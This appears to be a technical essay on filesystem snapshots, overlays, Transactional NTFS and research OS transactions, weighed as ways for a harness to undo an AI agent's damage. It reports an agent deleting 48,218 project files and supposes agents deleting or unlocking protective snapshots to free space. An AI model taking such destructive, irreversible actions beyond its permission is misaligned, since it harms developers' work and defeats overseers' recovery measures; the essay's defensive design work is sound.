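Like crash recovery, a saga automatically undoes work only after a failure. If the courier booking succeeds but the order was a mistake, nothing triggers the refund. Staff could still run the compensating transactions the next day, so a saga is somewhat better suited than an ordinary transaction to correcting completed mistakes.

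### What a shell lacks

Undo is easier in a database because one program controls every access to the data. That program can log each change and lock each row, since other programs normally don't access its files. A shell, by contrast, starts compilers, scripts and package managers that write files directly, while the developer's editor may be writing to the same folders. The kernel handles all of these writes and could in principle log and lock as a database does, but ordinary kernels do not log the old contents of every file. The log in NTFS, the standard Windows filesystem, mainly protects the filesystem's own structures.

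A database also has a limited set of operations with known effects, such as inserting, updating and deleting rows, and its designers have written a reversal for each. It can detect that two deposits to one account give the same total in either order. When a program writes to an ordinary file, the kernel receives only bytes and cannot determine whether they represent a deposit, a paragraph or part of a film. It also cannot easily lock the right files before a task begins. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) points out that agents discover what they need as they work, so a system often cannot identify conflicts in advance.

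Finally, programmers write database clients to handle rollbacks. If the database aborts a bank transfer to break a deadlock, the banking program receives an error and runs the transfer again with the same inputs. Few command-line tools are built this way, and most would stop if a file they had just written reverted to its old contents. An agent can try again, but it might take different steps the second time. Sun and colleagues' design allows this variation and requires only that the result pass certain checks before it commits. If an attempt fails, the system rolls back or compensates for the recoverable effects.

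## Copy-on-write filesystems and volume snapshots

A copy-on-write filesystem can preserve the old contents of every file on a volume without logging them, whether a shell script or an editor changes the files. ZFS and Btrfs are the main examples on Linux. Both resemble WAFL, which Network Appliance (now NetApp) built for its file servers in the early 1990s.

### How a single change reaches the drive

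A filesystem divides storage into blocks, often 4 KB each. Some blocks hold file contents, and index blocks hold the locations of other blocks. Together they form a tree, and the kernel finds any file by starting at the root and following these locations down.

Suppose a program changes a few bytes of `main.c`. ZFS makes the change in the following order, as Ahrens (2019), in *How ZFS Snapshots Really Work*, illustrates:

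1. ZFS writes a new version of the data block to a free place on the drive.
2. The index block above it still holds the old location, so ZFS writes a new version of that too. The new index block holds the changed block's new location and the same locations as before for its neighbours.
3. ZFS repeats this for each index block above, up to the top of the tree.
4. In a single write, ZFS updates the uberblock, the record that holds the location of the top of the tree.

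Until the last step, the uberblock leads only to the old tree. If the power fails during step 3, ZFS restarts with the old `main.c` and has nothing to repair.

Rewriting several index blocks for every small change would be slow, so these filesystems work in batches. In *File System Design for an NFS File Server Appliance*, Hitz, Lau and Malcolm write that WAFL collects hundreds of requests and writes each affected index block once. It switches to a new root at least every ten seconds. Between switches, it logs requests in battery-backed memory so that it can replay them after a crash. A server with 20 GB of data could restart in about a minute, because it did not have to check the whole filesystem for damage.

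ZFS and Btrfs call these batches transactions, and each batch takes effect entirely or not at all. However, the filesystem decides when a batch ends, and the batch contains everything that programs on the volume wrote in those few seconds. A developer cannot make all of `clean.sh` one batch and then abort it.

### Why a snapshot costs almost nothing to take

The old blocks are still on the drive, so the filesystem can take a snapshot by saving the old root and not reusing the blocks below it. WAFL copies one small record per snapshot, whatever the size of the volume. Hitz and colleagues compared this with Episode, an earlier filesystem that copied its entire table of files for each snapshot. They calculated that Episode could need 320 MB for each snapshot of a 10 GB volume, so ten snapshots would fill almost a third of the volume before anyone changed a file.

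In Btrfs, a snapshot and the original share a root block at first, and programs can write to either without affecting the other. ZFS snapshots are read-only, but users can create a writable version called a clone. Apple's APFS takes snapshots of whole volumes, which macOS uses for Time Machine backups.

A reflink applies the same idea to a single file. The copy shares the original's blocks, and the filesystem writes a new block only when a program changes one. APFS, Btrfs and the Linux filesystem XFS support this. A harness could use a reflink to save a file before editing it without duplicating its data, but it would need to know which file to save.

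According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), Btrfs and LVM (a Linux volume manager) take 10 to 100 milliseconds to create a snapshot and 10 milliseconds to 1 second to restore one. Copying a directory takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. An agent usually waits more than 100 milliseconds for the model's next response, so a harness could take a snapshot before every command.

### Which blocks the filesystem can reuse

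An ordinary filesystem can reuse a file's blocks as soon as a program deletes the file, but a filesystem with snapshots must first check that no snapshot needs them.

WAFL originally kept 32 bits for each block. One bit showed whether the live files used the block, and each snapshot had its own bit. WAFL could reuse the block when all the bits were zero. This scheme is simple but limits the number of snapshots, and WAFL kept at most 20.

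Btrfs counts the references to each block. Taking a snapshot adds one to the count on the shared root block. When Btrfs later makes a new version of an index block, it adds one to the count of every block that both versions point to. Deleting a snapshot lowers the count on its root. If a count reaches zero, Btrfs frees that block, lowers the counts of the blocks it pointed to, and repeats the check on each of them.

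ZFS records when it wrote each block. If a program deletes a block written after the latest snapshot, no snapshot can contain it, and ZFS frees it immediately. Otherwise, ZFS adds it to a "deadlist" of blocks that an earlier snapshot may still use.

Suppose ZFS takes a snapshot at noon each day. A program creates a file on Monday evening and deletes it on Tuesday evening, so only Tuesday's snapshot contains it. ZFS puts the file's blocks on the deadlist it stores with Wednesday's snapshot. If the user deletes Tuesday's snapshot, ZFS looks through that list and frees the blocks written after Monday's snapshot. It doesn't need to check any other snapshots, because a block that has left the live files never returns to them.

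The speed of freeing blocks depends on the method. The simplest method that Ahrens considers searches the tree and may read two blocks for each one it frees. On a drive that performs 200 random reads a second, with 8 KB blocks, this method frees 0.8 MB a second, while programs can write new data at about 200 MB a second. Deadlists sorted by age raise the rate to around 1,500 MB a second.

### How much space snapshots need

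Suppose a volume holds 100 GB of files. A user takes ten snapshots, and after each one, programs overwrite 50 MB. Ten full copies would take up 1 TB. The snapshots need extra space only for the old versions of overwritten blocks, which is 10 × 50 MB, or 0.5 GB, plus a little for index blocks. (The 50 MB has to count whole blocks, since changing one byte replaces all 4 KB of a WAFL block.)

The total is the same whether the programs overwrite one 50 MB file ten times or ten different 50 MB files once each, but deleting a snapshot frees different amounts of space in the two cases. With one file, every snapshot holds a different version, so deleting any of them frees 50 MB. With ten files, the second file's original version is in the first two snapshots, the third file's is in the first three, and so on. Deleting the first snapshot frees 50 MB, but deleting any other snapshot alone frees nothing.

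This makes space hard to account for. In an example from Ahrens, ZFS attributes 1, 2, 1 and 3 GB to four snapshots, but deleting all four would free 300 GB. The other 293 GB is in more than one snapshot, so ZFS does not attribute it to any of them.

Hitz and colleagues found that a week of snapshots typically took up 10% to 20% of a drive. An agent that repeatedly rebuilds a large program or replaces data sets could need far more space.

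Deleting files may free no space. If an agent deletes a 20 GB data set to make room on a full drive, the drive stays full until someone deletes every snapshot that contains the data set, which also removes the means of restoring it. An agent that did not know about the snapshots might go on deleting files, but only deleting those written since the last snapshot would free any space.

Snapshots preserve secrets in the same way. If an agent writes a password to a log and the filesystem takes a snapshot before the agent deletes the log, the password remains in the snapshot. On a WAFL server, users can open old versions of files through a hidden `.snapshot` subdirectory in every directory, so other programs may be able to read the password there. Portland State University's *ZFS Forensics* explains that copy-on-write can leave deleted data on the drive even without a snapshot. Changing the password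 is safer than trying to erase every copy.

### Snapshots of unfinished work

If a filesystem takes a crash-consistent snapshot while a program is halfway through its work, restoring the snapshot leaves the program's files much as a power failure at that moment would have. A database can normally repair its files from its write-ahead log, provided the snapshot captured the log and the data at the same instant. If they are on separate volumes and the log's snapshot was taken a second earlier, the data may include changes that are missing from the log, and the database cannot reverse those changes. Many other programs have no log. Git might leave a lock file that the developer has to delete, and an editor might leave a half-written document.

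Before an application-consistent snapshot, programs write their in-memory data to disk and pause briefly. On Windows, the Volume Shadow Copy service coordinates this by notifying database servers and other programs that support it before taking a snapshot.

A harness can take snapshots between commands, when the agent is least likely to be writing. DeltaBox, an agent sandbox by Dong and colleagues, saves its state only after the agent has finished an action and has no half-written files. On a developer's own computer, though, an editor or background program could still be writing then.

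### Snapshots below the filesystem

Many computers use filesystems without built-in snapshots, such as ext4 on Linux and NTFS on Windows. LVM and Volume Shadow Copy can take block-level snapshots of these volumes.

After an LVM snapshot, the filesystem continues to overwrite blocks in place. Before the first overwrite of each block, LVM copies the old contents to a reserved area. That overwrite therefore takes one read and two writes, but later writes to the same block need no extra I/O until the next snapshot.

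LVM does not track which blocks contain files, so it copies old contents even when a write goes to free space. If the reserved area fills up, the snapshot becomes unusable. With 10 GB reserved, a script that writes 20 GB of build output could destroy the snapshot even if it deletes no files. LVM's newer "thin" snapshots avoid the extra copying by sharing blocks. Volume Shadow Copy also has limited space, and Windows deletes the oldest shadow copies to make room.

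Linux's block-level snapshots also become slower to read as one builds on another, according to Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*.

A recent shadow copy might have saved most of the 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted from a Windows project. Unlike the hidden Git repositories that coding tools use, a shadow copy covers the whole volume. It would have included the files that Claude Code's script reached through junctions, as long as they were on that volume.

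### Overlay filesystems

Overlay filesystems store changes separately from the original files. Linux's OverlayFS combines a writable upper layer with one or more read-only lower layers. When a program first changes a file from a lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer and applies the change there. When a program deletes such a file, OverlayFS adds a marker called a whiteout to the upper layer to hide the original. A harness can undo all of an agent's changes by discarding the upper layer.

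An overlay therefore stages changes, but OverlayFS has no commit operation, as Wang and Zheng note. Another program must apply any accepted changes to the original files.

Renaming a file in OverlayFS can copy all of its data, even though the contents don't change. Moving a 10 GB video to another folder, for example, copies all 10 GB into the upper layer and leaves a whiteout at the old path. According to Zhong and colleagues, an optional setting avoids this for directories but not for single files. OverlayFS may also copy a large file to change one line.

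Reflinks reduce this overhead. In Dong and colleagues' tests on files of up to 1 MiB, the overhead of a 4 KiB edit grew with file size on ext4 but stayed flat on XFS with reflinks. Renames should benefit too, because they use the same copying step.

Even when a file was already in the upper layer, Zhong and colleagues found that sequential writes were 15% slower than on ext4 alone, and sequential reads of data already in memory were 23% slower.

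A single upper layer records only the combined result of the agent's commands. To undo 50 commands one at a time, the harness would have to freeze the upper layer after every command and add a new one. Unchanged files remain at the bottom, so the kernel may have to look through 50 layers to reach them. OverlayFS allows at most 500 layers, and it cannot add one without remounting, which is a problem while programs have files open. Some sandbox developers have modified OverlayFS to avoid remounting.

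### Undoing an agent's work from a snapshot

If the filesystem took a snapshot just before `clean.sh` ran, the developer can copy the source directory from the snapshot and leave everything else alone. On a WAFL server, the user can do this with one ordinary copy command, without an administrator's help. Copying back a deleted file is usually safe, since nobody can have edited it in the meantime. If the agent overwrote the file, the developer has to check for later edits first.

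Recovery is harder when nobody knows what the agent changed. ZFS can quickly find the files changed since a snapshot because it can skip any branch of the tree older than the snapshot. But the result mixes the agent's changes with those made by the developer's editor, browser and other programs. Giving the project its own ZFS filesystem or Btrfs subvolume would remove most of the unrelated changes, but a snapshot of it would miss the damage that agents often do outside the project.

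Rolling back the whole filesystem loses everyone's later work, and in ZFS it can also destroy newer snapshots. By default, the rollback command accepts only the most recent snapshot, and going further back requires an option that destroys all the newer ones, according to OpenZFS's *zfs-rollback* (2025).

Suppose a harness takes a snapshot before each of 20 commands, and the user thinks command 5 caused damage. Rolling ZFS back to the snapshot before command 5 destroys the 15 later snapshots. If the user then discovers that command 12 was to blame, the good work from commands 5 to 11 is gone. Taking one more snapshot before the rollback would not have helped, because the rollback would have destroyed that too. Zhong and colleagues add that such a rollback discards the evidence of what went wrong.

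ZFS also has to unmount the filesystem during a rollback, and the command fails if it cannot, according to Oracle's documentation. The user can force the unmount, but that may disrupt running programs. Cloning the old snapshot is usually better, since the user can inspect the clone and copy files from it while keeping the current files and all the snapshots.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different methods could undo one change to an agent's harness, such as an added tool, without disturbing a later, legitimate change. A program made both changes in each of 300 tasks. The limited snapshot in the table saved only the items that the first change had affected. The EvoUndo method had a language model write a recovery program for each change.

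| Method | Successes when the second change was in another part of the harness | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Limited snapshot | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything always removes the second change, so the zeros were inevitable. The limited snapshot worked every time when the two changes were in separate parts, but only about half the time when they were in the same part, such as different items in one list. EvoUndo never succeeded on a task where the limited snapshot failed.

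These tests used a small in-memory model of a harness's settings, tools and files, with full snapshots averaging about 1 KB, so they are weak evidence of how often restoring a real drive would destroy later work. The limited snapshot could also save exactly the items that the first change would affect, an advantage that a shell does not offer. With a copy-on-write snapshot, a harness can choose afterwards which files to restore, but it still needs a record of which ones the agent changed.

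### Protecting snapshots from the agent

A command such as `rm -rf` cannot delete files inside a read-only snapshot. A user or agent with administrator rights can still delete the snapshot itself, for example with `zfs destroy`.

Wang and Zheng list the need for administrator rights as a drawback of Btrfs and ZFS, because an agent without those rights cannot create its own branches. For undo, the restriction is useful because a separate privileged service can take the snapshots while the agent runs under an account that cannot delete them. This protection disappears if the agent's account can run administrator commands through `sudo` without a password. An agent with that access might well delete old snapshots to free space on a full drive.

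ZFS lets an administrator place a hold on a snapshot. Until someone releases the hold, attempts to destroy the snapshot fail with an error, according to OpenZFS's *zfs-hold* (2019). Oracle's *Holding ZFS Snapshots* recommends holds to keep automatic clean-up policies from accidentally deleting snapshots, which is similar to an agent deleting one carelessly. But an agent with administrator rights can release the hold, and one determined to free space may look up how. A hold also cannot protect against a command that overwrites the drive.

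A read-only replica on another machine is safer. ZFS can send just the blocks that changed between two snapshots, so updating the replica in the 100 GB example would transfer about 50 MB each time. Ideally, the second machine fetches the data from the first, so the agent's machine needs no credentials for the replica. The replica should also have its own schedule for deleting snapshots, because a tool that copies deletions would remove the old versions there too.

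Some storage services offer immutable backups, which a customer can lock until a fixed date. Under the strictest settings, even the customer's own administrators cannot delete them sooner. Such a lock could have protected PocketOS's backups from its agent. However, a locked backup may be hours old when it is needed, and the customer has to pay to store it until the lock expires. Nobody can remove a leaked password from it before then.

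## Transactional NTFS in Windows

Microsoft introduced Transactional NTFS, or TxF, with Windows Vista in 2007. It adds transactions to the NTFS filesystem, so a program can create, edit, rename and delete files and then commit or abort all the changes together. Microsoft now advises developers not to use it.

### What Microsoft promised

Olson presented TxF to Windows developers in the July 2007 article *Enhance Your Apps With File System Transactions*. Olson's job at Microsoft was to promote its products to programmers, so the article is partly advertising, but it clearly explains which problem TxF solves.

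Suppose a program keeps each document in a file and the document's details in a database. When a user saves a new version, the program writes it under a temporary name, commits the new details to the database and then renames the file. If the power fails between the last two steps, the database describes a version that is not yet in place. The programmer has to write code that detects this and cleans up the temporary file. With TxF, the program can make both changes in one transaction and let Windows handle recovery from the failure.

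Olson put the overhead at 1% to 2%, with none for programs that did not use TxF. Windows Update, System Restore and Task Scheduler already relied on TxF. Previously, losing power during an update could leave a computer needing a fresh installation of Windows. With TxF, Windows could reverse the unfinished update on restart.

These benefits all apply to work that fails partway. If a program written as Olson recommends deleted the wrong files without raising an error, it would commit the deletions.

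### One transaction on three files

Microsoft's *When to Use Transactional NTFS* gives the example of a tool that renames a page on a website and corrects the links to it. If the tool fails halfway, some links still lead to the old name. The pseudocode below is a small version of such a tool that rewrites one file, renames a second and deletes a third.

```
tx = CreateTransaction()

page = CreateFileTransacted("index.html", read and write, tx)
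WriteFile(page, text that links to rates.html)
CloseHandle(page)

MoveFileTransacted("prices.html", "rates.html", tx)
DeleteFileTransacted("prices-old.html", tx)

if every call succeeded:
    CommitTransaction(tx)
else:
    RollbackTransaction(tx)
```

The first line creates a transaction through the Kernel Transaction Manager (KTM), a component of the Windows kernel. KTM returns a handle, a reference that the program passes to later calls. Despite its name, `CreateFileTransacted` also opens existing files. The file handle it returns belongs to the transaction, so the program can write through it with the ordinary `WriteFile` function. The functions that rename and delete files take file names instead of handles, so the program needs special versions of them that also take the transaction's handle.

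In the forum thread *Transactional NTFS future* (Gilbert, 2012), a Microsoft engineer explained that KTM coordinates the transaction while NTFS changes the files. When the program first uses the transaction on a file, NTFS registers with KTM as a participant. At the end, KTM signals every participant to either commit or reverse its work. If the program closes the transaction's handle without committing, KTM aborts the transaction. A crash before the commit has the same effect, because Windows closes a crashed program's handles.

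If a program commits a transaction while it still has a deleted file open, the deletion does not happen, according to Microsoft's *How to Use Transactional NTFS*. File handles stop working when the transaction ends, so a program that keeps using one gets an error. Windows may also roll back a transaction at any time, for example because it has run out of resources, so the program has to be ready to start again.

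### The undo log and its cost

Like a database, TxF keeps an undo log. For a rename or a deletion, the log record contains everything needed to reverse the change. When a program overwrites part of a file, TxF saves the old contents in an undo file in a hidden directory and writes the new contents to the original file. The log record points to the undo file.

According to Microsoft's *Performance Considerations for Transactional NTFS*, TxF commits a transaction by writing the undo information to the drive, then the changed file contents, and finally a commit record. Because the new contents are on the drive before the commit record, recovery never has to repeat a committed change. It only has to reverse transactions that have no commit record.

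Overwriting is slow because each overwrite can add two random drive operations, one to read the old data and one to save it. Microsoft expected overwrites to be "much slower" than normal, but expected renames, deletions and additions to the end of a file to run at about normal speed if the program grouped many of them into each transaction. Olson's figure of 1% to 2% therefore cannot apply to every program. Olson did not describe the workload behind it, and Microsoft's guide gives no measurements.

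Rolling back a transaction can take about as long as making the changes did. If the computer crashes during a very large transaction, the rollback may delay the next start-up. ZFS avoids this delay because it has nothing to reverse after a crash.

### What other programs see

Until the website tool commits, other programs see the site as it was before.

| Change inside the transaction | What a program outside it finds |
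|---|---|
| Edit a file | The old contents; an attempt to write to the file fails |
| Create a file | No such file, but an attempt to create one with that name fails |
| Rename a file | The file under its old name |
| Delete a file | The file, still readable |

The failed write returns a "sharing violation", the same error Windows gives when another program has locked a file. Only one transaction at a time can modify a file. A transaction also cannot open a file that an ordinary program already has open for writing. Microsoft's *Programming Considerations for Transactional NTFS* adds that nobody can rename a folder while a transaction has an unfinished change to a file anywhere inside it.

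These locks make an exact rollback safe, as they do in a database. They would be a nuisance when a developer and an agent edit the same project on the same computer. If the agent changed `main.c` inside a transaction, the developer could not save changes to it until the transaction ended.

Transactions that read files get weaker protection. A transaction reads one consistent version of a file for as long as it keeps the file open, but it may get a newer version if it closes and reopens the file. Folder listings have no such protection, so files that ordinary programs add to a folder show up inside the transaction immediately.

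### Transactions that include the registry or a database

Microsoft also added transactions to the registry, the central store of settings in Windows. In *Beyond WinFX*, Kerr describes a chat program that lets the user move the folder containing old conversations. The program moves the folder and then records the new location in the registry. If the power fails between these steps, the program will look for the conversations in the wrong place. KTM can put both steps in one transaction.

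For databases, the program uses the Distributed Transaction Coordinator (DTC), a Windows service that runs a two-phase commit. The DTC checks whether each participant can commit. If all can, it tells them to commit; otherwise, it tells them to abort. Olson's document program could update a file and a SQL Server database together this way. According to Microsoft's *About Transactional NTFS*, such transactions could span several computers.

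Joint transactions were hardest to use on the system drive, where many people keep all their files. Windows must always be able to read its start-up files, so it could not leave them waiting for a decision from an outside coordinator. A developer had to put the program's files on a separate partition or give one directory its own transaction log. In the second case, the program had to start the recovery itself after a crash. Space in the system drive's log was also limited, even without an outside coordinator in charge. Microsoft's *TxF Glossary* explains that if the log fills up, Windows may abort an old transaction without waiting for the coordinator's decision. The database could then commit its half of the transaction while the files reverted.

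TxF does not work on files that use Windows's built-in file encryption, on filesystems other than NTFS, or on network shares. Microsoft's *LHS Feature Of The Week #1*, written before the server version of TxF came out, stated that SMB 2.0, a new version of the company's file-sharing protocol, would carry file transactions over a network. Microsoft's later documentation rules this out. A company that kept its documents on a shared file server therefore could not use TxF on those documents from its employees' computers.

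### Few users and a warning

By 9 August 2012, Microsoft had added a warning to its TxF documentation, strongly recommending other methods and stating that TxF may not be available in future versions of Windows. David Gilbert, who was developing software that monitors NTFS, quoted the warning in full that day when he asked other filesystem developers whether any major product used TxF.

One reply mentioned Windows Update. In another, a specialist at OSR, the company that runs the forum, said that in more than ten years of following TxF they had seen only two real uses, in installers and in the transactional registry. A few forum replies are weak evidence about the whole software industry, but they agree with Microsoft's *Alternatives to using Transactional NTFS*, which reports "extremely limited developer interest".

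Microsoft attributed the lack of interest mainly to TxF's complexity, and wanted to work on features that more customers valued. It said only that it was "considering deprecating" TxF. Gilbert concluded that TxF was too complicated and, without network support, too restrictive. Under either explanation, some developers may still have wanted file transactions in a different form.

TxF also created work for companies that did not use it. Antivirus programs and similar products intercept file operations through filter drivers, which had to distinguish a file opened inside a transaction from the same file opened outside it. The OSR specialist advised avoiding transactions wherever possible. Even after Microsoft had begun warning other developers against using TxF, it included TxF in the certification tests for filter drivers on Windows 8 and 8.1.

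### The recommended alternatives

For a program that saves one document, Microsoft recommends writing the new version to a separate file and then calling `ReplaceFile` to replace the original. This protects a single file from a half-finished save, but not a group of files, because a program that replaces three files in turn may crash after the second. The program also has to write out the whole document to change one line.

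Microsoft recommends Windows Installer to developers who need to update several files and the registry together. It can roll back a failed installation, but the developer has to describe the changes in an installation package beforehand, which is impractical for a program that decides what to change as it runs. Windows Installer also doesn't isolate the changes, so another program can read a mixture of old and new files during the installation.

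Programs that manage structured data can use a database, either SQL Server or the small Extensible Storage Engine that comes with Windows. They get mature transactions but no longer keep their data in ordinary files. Compilers and Git cannot open source code stored as rows in a table.

In the last scenario, Olson's, a file and a database record have to change together. Microsoft recommends FILESTREAM for this, a SQL Server feature that stores large items as files on an NTFS volume under the database's control. This suits a document-management program well, but the files have to belong to the database, so a transaction cannot include a file elsewhere on the drive.

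Most programs that save files need only the first of these, and `ReplaceFile` is much simpler than TxF. But none of the four lets a program change any set of existing files on a drive together and hide the changes from other programs until the commit, which an agent working on a software project would need to do.

### TxF in current Windows

Microsoft has warned that it may remove TxF but has not done so. In mid-2026, its reference page for `DeleteFileTransacted` still listed Windows Vista as the earliest supported version and did not list a last one. The interface should therefore still work on an NTFS volume in Windows 11, but a developer who relies on it risks losing it in a future version.

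Microsoft's newer filesystem, ReFS, has never had this feature. In January 2012, about seven months before Gilbert's question, Surendra Verma announced ReFS in *Building the next generation file system for Windows*. One aim was to leave out NTFS features that added complexity but had limited value. InfoQ (2012) listed ten omissions, including "user data transactions." Verma had presented NTFS's transactions at a storage conference in 2005, in *Transaction Support in the Windows NTFS File System*.

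ReFS still uses copy-on-write transactions for its own structures, much as ZFS does, but programs cannot group their own changes into a transaction.

According to the comparison in Microsoft's *Resilient File System (ReFS) overview*, ReFS has since added three of the ten missing features (named streams, sparse files and hard links), but not transactions. It has also added snapshots of individual files, which NTFS lacks.

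### Could an agent harness have used it?

On Windows, a harness could not hold the changes from each of an agent's commands in a transaction until the user had checked them, because the commands would write outside the transaction. Microsoft lists 16 functions that take a file name and a transaction, and a call to the ordinary version of any of them does not join a transaction. `del` and Python scripts call the ordinary functions, so their deletions take effect at once, even if the harness has a transaction open.

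The one small exception is that a program can inherit an open file from the program that started it, and that file can belong to a transaction. The harness could therefore send a command's printed output to a transacted file, but any file the command opened by name would still be outside the transaction.

Developers ran into the same problem in their own programs. mkennedy, in *System.Transactions and Windows Vista NTFS (Updated)*, found that the file functions in .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, did not join a surrounding transaction, unlike its database functions. diegov (2006) pointed out that a library function that saves data under a given file name opens the file itself, so the calling program cannot bring it into a transaction. diegov proposed a `txf:` prefix, so that any function given the name `txf:report.xml` would open `report.xml` in a transaction. This would have helped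 with file names that the agent typed, but not with those written into a script such as `clean.sh`.

Early test versions of Vista had the automatic behaviour a harness needs. After a program called `SetCurrentTransaction`, its ordinary file functions joined the transaction. Olson recalls a command that let an administrator start a transaction and run an existing program inside it. Microsoft removed the automatic behaviour before release because testing showed that developers using .NET and COM+, an older Microsoft framework, had trouble using it safely. Olson gives no example, but one possible problem is that if a library wrote an error log during the transaction, an abort would erase the log too. For an agent's work, capturing every write is an advantage, although losing the log would still make a failure harder to investigate.

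CodeProject's *TxF with XP* describes an attempt to restore the old behaviour from outside. It used Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting function calls, to make Notepad call `CreateFileTransacted` whenever it tried to open a file. At first this failed with the error "Implicit transactions are not supported", because `CreateFileTransacted` itself calls the ordinary function, which triggered the interception again. Switching the interception off during each call fixed the problem. When the user closed Notepad, a window offered the choice to commit, and answering "no" restored the original file.

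Notepad is an easy case. The code intercepted only file opens, so deletions and renames would have needed separate handling. In a program with several threads, one thread could open a file while another had the interception switched off. The code also created a separate transaction for each program, so if an agent's script ran a code generator and then a compiler, the compiler would not see the files the generator had just written. A serious version would have to share one transaction among all the programs a command started.

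A harness could use TxF safely for its own editing tools, since its developers control which functions those tools call. But the agent could not test its edits before the harness committed them, and TxF offers no undo after a commit. If the agent corrected a bug inside a transaction and then ran the tests through the shell, the tests would read the old code. A program can save intermediate versions of a file, called miniversions, but Windows discards them when the transaction ends.

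The Windows project from which Claude Code deleted 48,218 files was probably on an NTFS drive. Transactional NTFS (TxF) would have protected those files only if Claude Code had written its script to call the transacted functions and leave the transaction open until the developer had checked for missing files.

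## Research systems that extended transactions to the operating system

A transaction in Transactional NTFS would not cover the deletions made by `clean.sh`, because the script calls Windows's ordinary file functions. A kernel can avoid this problem by applying transactions to the ordinary system calls, whichever program makes them. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes TxOS, a modified version of Linux that does this.

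### How TxOS runs a transaction

A program calls `sys_xbegin()` to start a transaction, makes its usual system calls, and then calls `sys_xend()` to commit or `sys_xabort()` to abort. Any program it starts in between joins the transaction, even if that program wasn't written to use transactions. If a harness ran `clean.sh` this way, the deletion of the source code would be visible to the script and the tools it called, but not to the developer's editor.

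The kernel keeps an object in memory for each file in use, which holds details such as the file's size and permissions. Suppose a transaction changes a file's permissions so that only its owner can write to it:

1. TxOS makes a private copy of the object's data. The transaction changes this copy, while other programs use the original.
2. TxOS marks the original to show that this transaction is changing it.
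3. At `sys_xend()`, TxOS locks every object the transaction has used. It takes the locks in a fixed order, so that two commits cannot deadlock, and checks that the transaction has not lost a conflict.
4. It makes the kernel's object point to the private copy instead of the old data, and releases the locks.

TxOS aborts a transaction by discarding its private copies. Other programs don't have to wait for it to restore old values, because there are none to write back. TxOS also keeps changed file data in memory until the commit, so the whole transaction has to fit in memory. The filesystem must then write all the changes to the drive or none of them. One developer adapted the Linux filesystem ext3 to do this in less than a month, and the adapted version passed more than 1,000 simulated power-failure tests.

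Two transactions conflict if they use the same object and at least one of them changes it. TxOS lets the one with the higher priority continue, or the older one if their priorities are equal, and aborts the other. Two transactions can still create different files in the same directory without conflicting. TxOS cannot abort an ordinary program, because it keeps no private copies of that program's work. If an ordinary program conflicts with a transaction, TxOS either puts the program to sleep or aborts the transaction.

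If a developer tried to save a file that an agent's transaction had changed, either the editor would freeze or the agent would lose its work. Porter and colleagues suggest that an operating system might limit the size of transactions to keep a long one from tying up resources indefinitely.

### A race between checking a file and using it

The standard example of what TxOS prevents is an attack on a program that has administrator rights but writes files for ordinary users. Such a program should check that the user may write to a file before opening it. An attacker can exploit the gap between the two steps:

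1. The program asks the kernel whether the user may write to `foo`. The user owns `foo`, so the answer is yes.
2. The attacker replaces `foo` with a symbolic link, a name that leads to another file. This one leads to the system's password file.
3. The program opens `foo`, follows the link and overwrites the password file.

In TxOS, the programmer puts the code that checks, opens and writes to the file in one transaction. If the attacker tries to create the link after the unfinished transaction has looked up `foo`, TxOS detects the conflict and puts the attacker's program to sleep. If the attacker creates the link before the transaction starts, the access check fails because `foo` already points to the password file.

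Porter and colleagues tested this with published attack code that fills the computer's memory, forcing the victim program to wait for the drive between checking a file and opening it. The attack succeeded nearly every time on ordinary Linux and failed on TxOS, where the protected program was not measurably slower. A harness that checks whether a path is inside the project before allowing a write could have the same gap between the check and the write, especially if several agents are running.

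### Effects that TxOS cannot roll back

TxOS can delay some effects until a transaction commits. If a program sends a signal (a brief notification to another process) during a transaction, TxOS holds it back and discards it if the transaction aborts. But TxOS fully or partly supports only 150 of Linux's 303 system calls, and it doesn't support network connections. When a transaction makes an unsupported call, TxOS either aborts the transaction or only logs a warning, depending on what the programmer chose at the start.

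If `clean.sh` ran under the first setting, its attempt to reach the mail server would abort the transaction. The source code would be safe, but the script could never finish. Under the second setting, the emails would go out immediately, and a later abort would restore only the local files.

TxOS holds messages to programs outside a transaction until the commit, so a program that sends one and waits for a reply before committing will wait forever. Porter and colleagues had to modify the installation package for OpenSSH, a remote-login program, because its script signaled the running server to stop and waited for it to exit.

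An agent's model must read the output of one command before choosing the next. A harness outside the transaction would not receive that output until the commit, and a harness inside it would have to make an unsupported call to reach the model. TxOS is therefore better suited to a single command followed by checks chosen in advance than to an agent's whole task.

### What TxOS cost

Most programs that don't use transactions barely slow down. Compiling the Linux kernel took 3 minutes 28 seconds on TxOS and 3 minutes 24 seconds on ordinary Linux. Individual file calls outside a transaction took 29% longer on average, but programs spend most of their time on other work. A call in a transaction of its own took 6.6 times as long as on Linux. Larger transactions spread that cost over more work, as these times with ext3 show:

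| Task | Linux | TxOS, in transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a text editor | 3.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Install OpenSSH | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Install Subversion, a version-control program | 1.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Create 10,000 small files | 10.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Delete 10,000 small files | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Write to random places in a 100 MB file | 84.3 s | 4.2 s |

TxOS gets its large speed-ups from grouping writes. It sends the drive all of a transaction's changes at once, so the drive can write them in an efficient order.

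In another test, the installer for a faulty OpenSSH package reported failure, and TxOS rolled the installation back. This kind of rollback keeps other programs' unrelated changes, which restoring a snapshot of the whole filesystem would erase. However, it depended on the installer reporting an error, and `clean.sh` reports success. A harness would need its own check before committing, such as looking for missing source files from inside the transaction.

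OSCAR Lab, a research group, offers the TxOS source code for download and describes the system as a proof of concept. TxOS is based on Linux kernel 2.6.22.6 and was never merged into the main kernel.

### QuickSilver

QuickSilver, an experimental operating system from IBM, ran every program in a transaction, whether or not its programmer asked for one. The transaction committed if the program exited normally and aborted if it ended abnormally (Schmuck and Wyllie, 1991, *Experience with Transactions in QuickSilver*). This also protected unmodified programs from AIX, IBM's version of Unix. A user could also run several programs in one transaction from the shell and then commit or abort all their work.

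Each part of QuickSilver could respond to an abort in its own way, as Haskin, Malachi and colleagues described in *Recovery Management in Quicksilver*. For example, the filesystem restored a program's files, while the window manager closed the program's windows.

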